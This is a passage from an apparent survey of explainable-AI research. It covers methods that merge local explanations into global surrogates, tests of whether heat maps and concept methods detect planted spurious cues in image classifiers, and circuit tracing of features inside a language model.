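| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |
| CohEx without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID (adapted) | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |

CohEx removed most of the outside influence, but two runs on the same data can produce quite different cohorts. A user who sees only one run may mistake a chance effect of the starting points for a property of the model. A list of importances for each cohort also cannot predict outputs, so Meng and colleagues could not measure its fidelity or compare it with a surrogate's.

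Some methods, such as VINE and REPID, look for regions where a feature has a consistent effect. They start from individual conditional expectation curves, which show how the output for one input changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the model x1·x2, the curve for x1 rises if x2 = 1 and falls if x2 = −1. The average of the curves is flat, so x1 appears to have no effect. Splitting the data by x2 gives two groups, each with one consistent curve, and the need for this split shows that x1 and x2 interact.

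VINE clusters curves by similarity, so a group can contain distant inputs and have no simple description. REPID instead grows a tree, so each region is defined by a condition such as "x2 = 1". GADGET finds splits that work for several features at once. Meng and colleagues replaced REPID's curves with SHAP values to make the comparison even, so the table does not report results for the original REPID.

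*GLEAMS* (2024) goes further by producing a model that can predict. It repeatedly splits the input space into rectangular cells until a linear model fits the black box well in each. For x1·x2, one split on x1 is enough, because the model is x2 on one side and −x2 on the other. The coefficients in a cell are the local explanation for every input there. *GLEAMS* builds the global surrogate first and takes the local explanations from it, which reverses the usual order.

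### Merging rules

Rules are easier to combine than attributions because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed starting with one rule for every training input. Their algorithm finds the two rules that apply to the most similar sets of inputs, replaces them with a more general rule, and repeats this until one rule is left. It then keeps the set of rules from the stage with the best balance between fidelity and size. They assume that similar inputs have similar explanations, and argue that a model that violates this assumption has probably overfitted its training data.

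In a preliminary test on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, the algorithm reduced about 600 local rules to about 50. The smaller set had fidelity comparable to that of both the full set and a decision tree trained globally on the same black box.

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a full method. It measures the similarity of two sets of rules as the number of inputs that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. It takes the most similar pair and looks for inputs to which rules from both sets apply. If the rules agree on the label, it joins them by widening the conditions on features they share and dropping all other conditions. If they disagree, it keeps the more accurate rule and shrinks the other. For example, a rule for people aged 20 and over shrinks to ages 20 to 25 when it conflicts with a more accurate rule for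 people aged 25 and over. GLocalX accepts a merger only if it improves a score that rewards fidelity and short rules, and at the end it discards the least faithful rules.

Joining local rules can lose the structure they contained. For the switch that returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 otherwise, the rules "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, so 1" and "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, so 1" are both always correct. They share only the condition on x2, so joining them gives "x2 = 1, so 1". This rule is wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers and omits x1, which determines whether the switch returns x2 or x3. Whether GLocalX accepts the joined rule depends on how its score weighs fidelity against rule length.

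Setzu and colleagues compared their method with globally trained surrogates. The next table gives the share of test records that each surrogate labeled the same way as the black box. The small trees had at most four levels of questions.

| Data and black box | GLocalX (rules) | Small tree | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.880 |
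| Income, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.876 |
| Income, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.627 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.696 |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.794 |
| Credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

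In every row, the merged rules had higher fidelity than the unmerged collection of local rules. GLocalX beat the small tree four times and lost to it four times. The full tree beat GLocalX seven times out of eight, but was far too large to read. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the credit test set had only 89 records.

The main advantage of GLocalX is therefore that it uses fewer rules, though this is less certain than it looks. Setzu and colleagues list 24 to 30 rules for the small trees, but a tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 16, so their count may include other parts of the tree. GLocalX rules can also conflict, whereas a tree gives exactly one answer for every input. Two of the six rules printed for COMPAS give opposite predictions for a 30-year-old man with five earlier offences who has spent little time in prison. GLocalX then follows the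 more accurate rule, so a reader needs to know each rule's accuracy as well as its conditions.

More rules did not always give higher fidelity. For the neural network trained on the income data, fidelity was 0.872 with 53 rules, 0.911 with 10 and 0.909 with 3. Setzu and colleagues think some poor rules survive because they happen to do well on the small batches of data used for merging, and then make the final predictions worse.

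### Keeping a few local models

LIME's linear models can also make predictions for inputs other than the ones they explain, so one can generate many of these models and keep the few that together best imitate the black box.

In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) give each local model a ball around its input. Their method selects at most K models whose balls together contain as many data points as possible. Every selected model must agree with the black box on at least a share φ of the points in its ball. They state this as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly, so they do not need a greedy approximation.

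They tested the method on a random forest that predicted the course of Parkinson's disease. At every budget, their selections covered more patients than submodular pick or a selection of anchors did. Decision trees trained globally did at least as well as the local models on both fidelity and coverage when the forest predicted only whether a patient had the disease. When it predicted one of five classes, the local models reached a fidelity of 0.9, compared with about 0.7 for the trees.

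However, the local models reached a fidelity of 0.9 while covering only 40–50% of patients, whereas the trees covered everyone. The local models therefore reproduced the forest's prediction for at most half of all patients, compared with about 70% for the trees. They may also have covered the easy cases, so a fair comparison would need the trees' fidelity on the same patients. An explanation that leaves out difficult cases can still be better than one that is often wrong, but it is not a global explanation.

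*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) applies every local model to every training input and records the errors. At each step, a greedy algorithm then adds the local model that most improves a combination of average error and coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one chosen model has an error within a set tolerance.

In the earlier example, x1·x2, the linear approximation at (1,1) is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives the correct output for three of the four inputs but −3 instead of 1 at (−1,−1). The approximation at (−1,−1) is −x1 − x2 − 1, which is wrong only at (1,1). Together the two approximations have full coverage. But a reader who wants to predict the output at (−1,−1) must know which one to use, and coverage assumes that the reader always picks the right one. For new inputs, ExplainReduce uses the local model that worked best for the nearest training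 input.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, half with numerical outputs and half with classes. They usually started with 500 local models. Keeping about five often gave errors on new inputs as low as keeping all of them, and adding more helped little. For a random forest that distinguishes two kinds of particle jets, the method kept four models whose coefficients agreed with physical theory, such as the prediction that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

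ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick, GLocalX and the method of Li and colleagues on nearly every dataset where those methods could be applied. But on the income data, a single linear model trained globally had a lower average error on new inputs than the full set of local models. The local models did better on the training data, and the single model was accurate to within the tolerance for only about 60% of inputs. The reversal probably arose because each training input could be matched with the local model that fitted it best, while new inputs had to rely on their neighbours. The comparison did not include a globally trained tree, which would have been a stronger baseline than one linear model.

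The local models may also get worse as black boxes become more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) trained networks with more and more layers on five datasets and found that the fidelity of LIME's linear models fell steeply, even near the inputs they explained. A more flexible local model kept its fidelity, but such models are harder to read and to combine.

### Image classifiers

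All these methods need features that mean the same thing for every input, as income does. Patches in the same corner of two photographs can show unrelated things, so Ribeiro and colleagues left submodular pick for images to future work.

Meng and colleagues avoided the problem by using small images of handwritten digits, all centred and cropped in the same way. They divided the explanations of a network with 94% accuracy into four cohorts. CohEx again greatly reduced the influence of inputs outside each cohort. But the variation within cohorts was 1.31, hardly better than the best competing method's 1.33, and the agreement between runs was only 33%. It is unclear whether any of these results would hold for ordinary photographs.

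Pedreschi and colleagues suggest using another system to translate each picture into named objects, then merging rules such as "if there is a large white area behind the animal, it is a wolf". They acknowledge that this explains one black box with another, but consider this acceptable if people already understand or trust the second one. The merged rules could still describe only what the second system recognises.

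### What a high fidelity score establishes

Most of these tests measure success by fidelity. A high score shows only that the surrogate and the model usually agree on a particular set of inputs.

The fidelity score depends heavily on which inputs are in the test set. The false rule that x1·x2 returns 1 only when both features are 1 has a fidelity of 0.75 if the four inputs are equally common. If (−1,−1) makes up only 1% of the test set, the same rule scores 0.99. If a lender's model accepts 80% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everybody has a fidelity of 0.8. Setzu and colleagues do not report the fidelity of such a baseline, which makes scores such as 0.786 hard to interpret.

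Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how fidelity varies across real data. He trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and approximated it with a linear surrogate. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs for the middle group and the top tenth, but only 29% for the bottom tenth. Some of this drop may come from the measure, because the same error lowers the score more in a group where the outputs vary less. Still, a single score for the whole population would have hidden the difference.

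Even a surrogate that closely matches a model's outputs can miss what makes the model accurate. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%, so a reader who studied only the surrogate would have missed whatever made the network better than a linear model.

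A surrogate can also match the model's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a lender's model uses only postcodes, and everyone in the data who shares a postcode also has the same income. A tree that uses only income could then have perfect fidelity, although it identifies the wrong feature. The error would show up only when someone moved to a different postcode without a change in income. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) warns that surrogates may not fully replicate the reasoning of the black box. Its method requires a global surrogate to agree with counterfactual explanations of individual outputs as well. This requirement would reveal the income tree's error, because a counterfactual that changes only the postcode alters the lender's decision but not the tree's.

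Local explanations can thus help check a global surrogate even where they work poorly for building one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting regions where the local and global views disagree and marking them as unreliable, since a global surrogate may smooth over distinct kinds of behaviour.

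## Experiments on models with a known flaw

The decision tree that imitated a lender's model used income, while the model itself used postcode. With most trained models, nobody could detect such an error, because nobody knows which features the model uses. Some researchers therefore train models with a known flaw. They add a false cue to the training data, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class, and the model learns to rely on it. They then know one part of the model's global logic and can test whether a collection of local explanations reveals it.

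### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small neural network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified skies and bamboo forests without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

A good explanation should therefore attribute its outputs to the background. They made heat maps, which are feature attributions with a number for each pixel, using 15 methods that included LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They compared each heat map with a mask that attributes the output entirely to the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Most of the heat maps pointed to the flaw. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70,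 but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. With a second mask, weighted by a heat map of the background alone, every method scored at least 0.78. This test is easier because the mask itself comes partly from a heat map.

Heat maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much the same as one from a model that had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heat map even after the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. Günther and colleagues cite the study as a sign that local explanations are hard to use even for debugging, although the background result is an exception.

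The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model. Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 4, 4 or 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 or 3 for a model with a planted background. Most testers said that the heat maps of the model with the planted background highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions are less likely to expose a model that relies on a false cue, since its predictions are usually right as long as the cue is present.

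### Confirming a suspected cue and discovering an unsuspected one

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, which tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what the false cue is. Their tasks were estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. As the false cue, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

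To check whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers took images that it assigned to other classes, added the cue, and recorded how often the prediction switched to the affected class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% for every cue and class.

A user who suspects the tag can generate heat maps for images that contain it and check whether they highlight it. The table gives the similarity between these heat maps and a map that highlights only the tag.

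| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

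The heat maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it, and for the dogs the two cases hardly differ. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, which fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that Integrated Gradients cannot reliably show whether an output depends on a feature. The heat maps do even worse on the blur. Even when a model relies on it, their similarity to the correct map is only 0.13 to 0.35.

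A user who does not suspect a flaw may see only images without the cue. To simulate this, the researchers compared the heat maps that spurious and normal models produced for such images. For the hands and the tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but the evidence is less clear. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so for three methods the flawed models did produce different heat maps. However, a difference does not tell the user what is wrong, and someone who has been given one model has no normal model to compare it with. The test is also harsh in excluding images with the cue. A model learns a cue only if it is fairly common in the training data, so a user who explained enough training images would probably come across it.

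*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful position. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown cues, and its subtitle states that some "may be effective". It also compares spurious models with normal ones. This can show that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but not that a user would find it.

Concept-based methods explain a model in terms of concepts that people can name, rather than pixels. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user collects images that show a concept, such as a tag or a finger joint. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on others, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then measures how sensitive a class's score is to movement in that direction. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected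 reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than heat maps. But to detect reliance on the tag, the user had to think of testing for it. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

Another method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. It isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

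The researchers also tested influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affects the model's error on a given image. If the given image has a tag, more of the top-ranked training images have one too, but again the user has to know which image to start from. The ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because in flawed models more of the top-ranked images belonged to the same class as the explained image, which people usually take as a good sign.

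Finally, 200 people rated models of dog breeds on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
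| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model.

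Someone who suspects that a model relies on a tag can test this better without an explanation, by pasting the tag into other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to establish that their models were flawed. Local explanations would be most useful for discovering a cue that nobody has thought of, but they performed worst at this in these experiments.

### Clustering heat maps

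The best case for using heat maps to discover flaws comes from spectral relevance analysis, a method for analysing large collections of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.) Reading heat maps one at a time works only if the misleading cue is common. For a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once, a reader needs 14 random heat maps if it appears in a fifth of the images, but 299 if it appears in 1% of them, and the reader still has to recognise it.

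The method works as follows.

1. Make a heat map for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and passes the credit back through the layers. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until all the credit has reached the pixels.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
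3. Link each heat map to the ones most similar to it, which gives a network of heat maps.
4. Calculate how many groups the network contains, using the eigenvalues described below.
5. Show the groups to a person, who looks at example images and works out what each group has in common.

For step 4, let W be the table of links between heat maps, and D the diagonal table with each heat map's total number of links. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the rest. Suppose there are four heat maps, with links only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connects heat maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1, and the jump still comes after the second one.

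Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. They were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 82% and 80%. But the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted the hurdles of a show-jumping course, and the other two highlighted a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

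About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers erased the tag from one photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The benchmark had been in use for years without anyone reporting the tags.

The horse example shows only that clustering can find a known flaw again, because researchers had already found the tag by inspecting heat maps by hand. A flaw in the neural network's recognition of aeroplanes is better evidence that clustering can discover new ones, because manual inspection of heat maps for all 20 classes had missed it. The eigenvalues for this class had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heat maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs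 by repeating the pixels at their borders, which added plain strips of sky to pictures of aeroplanes in flight.

Padding the images in other ways tested whether the network used the strips. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky-blue strips lowered it much less. Adding plain strips to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane scores. Local explanations had therefore revealed an unsuspected cue, although the network did not depend mainly on the strips to recognise aeroplanes.

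People still had to choose which groups to examine, recognise that a patch of credit in a corner was a copyright tag, and decide that a tag was not a legitimate reason to predict a horse. They also devised the experiments that confirmed both cues. The Fisher vector classifier also relied on plain sky in the upper part of aeroplane pictures, which showed more clearly in a two-dimensional plot of the heat maps than in the eigenvalues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds scores that rank groups and classes by how suspicious they are, based on how well the groups separate. These scores help a person decide where to look first, but a well-separated group can still reflect a good reason for a prediction.

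The method also depends on where a cue appears, because it compares heat maps cell by cell. This is probably why the same tag formed separate groups in upright and wide photographs. A cue whose position varied from picture to picture would be harder to find. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, handles this by first warping the heat maps to fit a standard brain, but ordinary photographs have no such template.

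### Whether discovery has improved

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) independently tested spectral relevance analysis on cues that were sometimes more complicated than a tag. They used five sets of images, four of them in two versions. In one version of a set of faces, a bold watermark went with smiling 98% of the time. A network trained on these faces was 94% accurate on validation images with the same watermarks, but only 51% accurate when bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes.

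They then tried to sort the images by cue, using heat maps. They tested different layers of the network, different ways of preparing the heat maps and four clustering algorithms, and grouped the images by hand where necessary. They got usable groups for five of the nine versions. The method worked on both versions of a simple artificial set in which the cue was the brightness of the background. It failed on both versions of a set where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender, which shows up in many parts of a face.

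Some of the successes took extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender knew what the cues were and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the results.

Even usable groups contained errors. Delzer and Bender used these groups to repair the networks with four correction methods that need labels showing which images contain the cue. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the cue was size, the uncorrected network had an average accuracy of 72.5% across the groups. The four methods raised this to between 76.6% and 82.7% with the true labels, but accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 78.3% with labels from the clusters, so one repair made the network less accurate.

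*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that looks for minimal sufficient reasons made of concepts instead of features. It erases concepts from the network's internal activity and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The method finds these sets of concepts for each image and counts how often each set occurs across a collection, such as all correctly classified ships. In the paper's tests, a few short sets were enough to explain most of the images. "Harbour" was enough for some ships and "forest" for some deer, which suggests that the models relied on the surroundings.

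This summary is easier to read than a group of heat maps, and unlike TCAV, the method can detect concepts that matter only in combination. But the user must supply the list of concepts and say which behaviour to explain. A long list may include concepts that nobody specifically suspected, so this is less restrictive than testing one suspicion at a time, but if "hospital tag" is not on the list, the method cannot identify it.

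Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Delzer and Bender also tested, requires less foresight. It changes each image just enough to alter the model's decision, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If a bolder watermark makes the model predict a smile, a teacher who knows what a smile is can see that the person is still not smiling, even without suspecting watermarks. The share of altered images whose true class changes is a global measure of how far the model uses the right features, built entirely from local explanations.

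The method then adds the misleading images to the training data with their correct labels. On the faces with watermarks, this raised accuracy on the balanced test from 51% to 80%. The method had the best average accuracy on six of the nine versions when the other methods had the true labels, but it brought no improvement on one set of tissue images. A network trained on unbiased data served as the teacher, so the experiment does not show how well people would do in that role. It also did not test whether anyone could say what the flaw was, only whether it became smaller.

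Researchers therefore have better ways to produce candidate cues. But the independent test of clustering gives little reason to think that a person without prior knowledge can now reliably find a cue they didn't suspect.

### Planted cues and the rest of the model

Planted cues are usually simpler than the cues a model learns by itself. The tag, the stripes and the watermark were each confined to one part of the image, and the 2022 study kept only the flawed models that followed the cue more than 85% of the time. A lender's model might use postcode as a partial substitute for income, and only for young applicants. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests may not apply to real situations, and calls for a collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models. Failures probably generalize better than successes,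 because a method that misses a blurred background is unlikely to find a subtler cue, while one that finds a tag may still miss the lender's use of postcode.

Finding a flaw also falls far short of understanding the model. Someone who learned about the copyright tags could predict what the Fisher vector classifier would do with a tagged photograph of a car, but would still not know that it recognised boats by the water around them or that it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

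## Studies of circuits inside language models, one prompt at a time

Most of the explanations so far relate a model's inputs to its outputs and treat the steps in between as unknown. Very different models can agree on that relation at a single input, as the product and the average of x1 and x2 did at (1,1). Reading the two programs would show that one multiplies and the other adds. A neural network's weights are its counterpart to a program. They are the same for every input, so a component that someone finds by studying one input is also available on all the others. This is the appeal of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

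### The philosophical case for studying mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that the usual practice, which they call divide and conquer, cannot show how a model works as a whole. Researchers develop many explanation methods and pick one to suit each situation. LIME can help someone choose between two classifiers, and a counterfactual can help a rejected applicant decide what to change. But such methods, even when several are applied independently, do not show how the model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or how it will behave in a new setting. Kästner and Crook think researchers should instead proceed like biologists, by splitting the system into parts, finding out what each part does, and testing the result with experiments.

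One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heat map that highlighted the label would not explain why it outweighed the fruit in CLIP's classification. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and predicts it for other objects.

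Sticking labels on many objects could also show how general the error is, without examining the network's internals. Studying the neurons adds a reason to expect the same error with objects that nobody has tried. The claim about piecemeal explanation is also too strong if it concerns only behaviour, since enough SHAP values recover an additive model completely. However, Kästner and Crook want to explain more than behaviour. They distinguish global explanations, which give some information about a whole model, from holistic ones, which capture its entire functional structure. They acknowledge that holistic explanations take much more time and labour.

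Their argument does not settle whether mechanistic research must also work piece by piece. The best-known recent method for language models explains one output on one prompt, so its explanations are also local.

### How circuit tracing works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which a series of layers updates. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position to another. The attention pattern is the set of percentages that determines how much each position takes from the others. A block of neurons called an MLP then processes each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP both add their results to the residual stream.

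Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units "features", although the units are part of the network, not the input.

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if the result exceeds a threshold. It then contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once.
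2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record its attention patterns and the error that the transcoder makes at each layer and position.
3. Build a local replacement model for this prompt. It uses the transcoder's features, keeps the attention patterns frozen at their recorded values, and adds the recorded errors back in. It also freezes the factors that rescale the residual stream.
4. Draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on this prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the strength A = a·w, where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection. Because of the freezing, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.
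5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting story by suppressing features in the original model.

The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on its prompt only because step 3 adds the errors back in. A harder test runs the transcoder without the recorded errors or frozen patterns. For an 18-layer test model, a transcoder with 10 million features then predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. Still, a surrogate whose predictions differ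 this often does not reliably describe the model across inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which may hold only near one point, just as a tangent to the curve sin(100x)/100 matches it only close to where they touch. To test how closely the replacement model resembles the original, they perturbed both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

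The method nonetheless finds mechanisms that nobody could have inferred from the inputs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=", one path in the graph estimates the approximate size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The last-digit path contains a feature that acts like an addition-table entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path stopped working and the model answered 98, with the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

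### What a single graph leaves out

Freezing attention hides why the model moved information from one position to another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not that it attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". Suppose the last position directs 90% of its attention to "Sally". Every edge that runs through this link then includes a factor of 0.9. On another prompt the factor might be 0.05, and a reader could not predict the change from the first graph.

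The omission can remove the whole explanation. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)" when that option is correct, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a listing of the Anthropic team's publications, a July 2025 follow-up explained attention patterns through pairs of features and added this information to the graphs.

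The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues needed more than one prompt to find these features. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictitious Michael Batkin.

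Combining graphs is difficult even when the outputs are identical. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore describes each prompt more accurately but makes it harder to see what the prompts have in common.

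### Connections that hold for every prompt

Researchers might avoid combining graphs by reading the connections between features directly from the weights. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain why this looks promising in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. When one feature feeds another without passing through attention, its contribution is its activity times a fixed number. If the first feature is active on a new prompt, the second will therefore probably be active too, unless other features oppose it.

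This constant number, called a virtual weight, measures how much the direction one feature writes to in the residual stream overlaps with the direction the other reads from. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so unrelated features have to overlap, and the resulting connections are called interference. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three directions spread evenly around a circle have an overlap of −1/2 with each other, so writing to one always disturbs the other two. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature for saying the name of a game and found that many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if no real text ever activates both.

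Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the features are active together. If aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the source and the target, the adjusted weight is

V · E[aₛ·aₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average over a large body of text. They call this target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It is close to averaging the attribution graphs of many prompts, except that it leaves out connections through attention. Suppose a target feature has an activity of 1 on 2% of tokens and is otherwise silent, and that it has three possible sources.

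| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature | 8 | only in texts where the target plays no role | 0 |
| Feature that blocks the target | −6 | whenever it is active, the target is silent | 0 |
| Feature that helps activate the target | 1 | at strength 3 on half of the target's tokens | 1.5 |

The adjustment removes the interference and brings the helpful source to the top. But it also removes the blocking feature, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that some tiny virtual weights become large after the adjustment. They conclude that global connections are mostly hard to understand.

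Arithmetic was an exception. The researchers took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5. This is a global explanation for all of these sums, but few tasks allow researchers to list every input. Even for arithmetic, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text samples alone, such as mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

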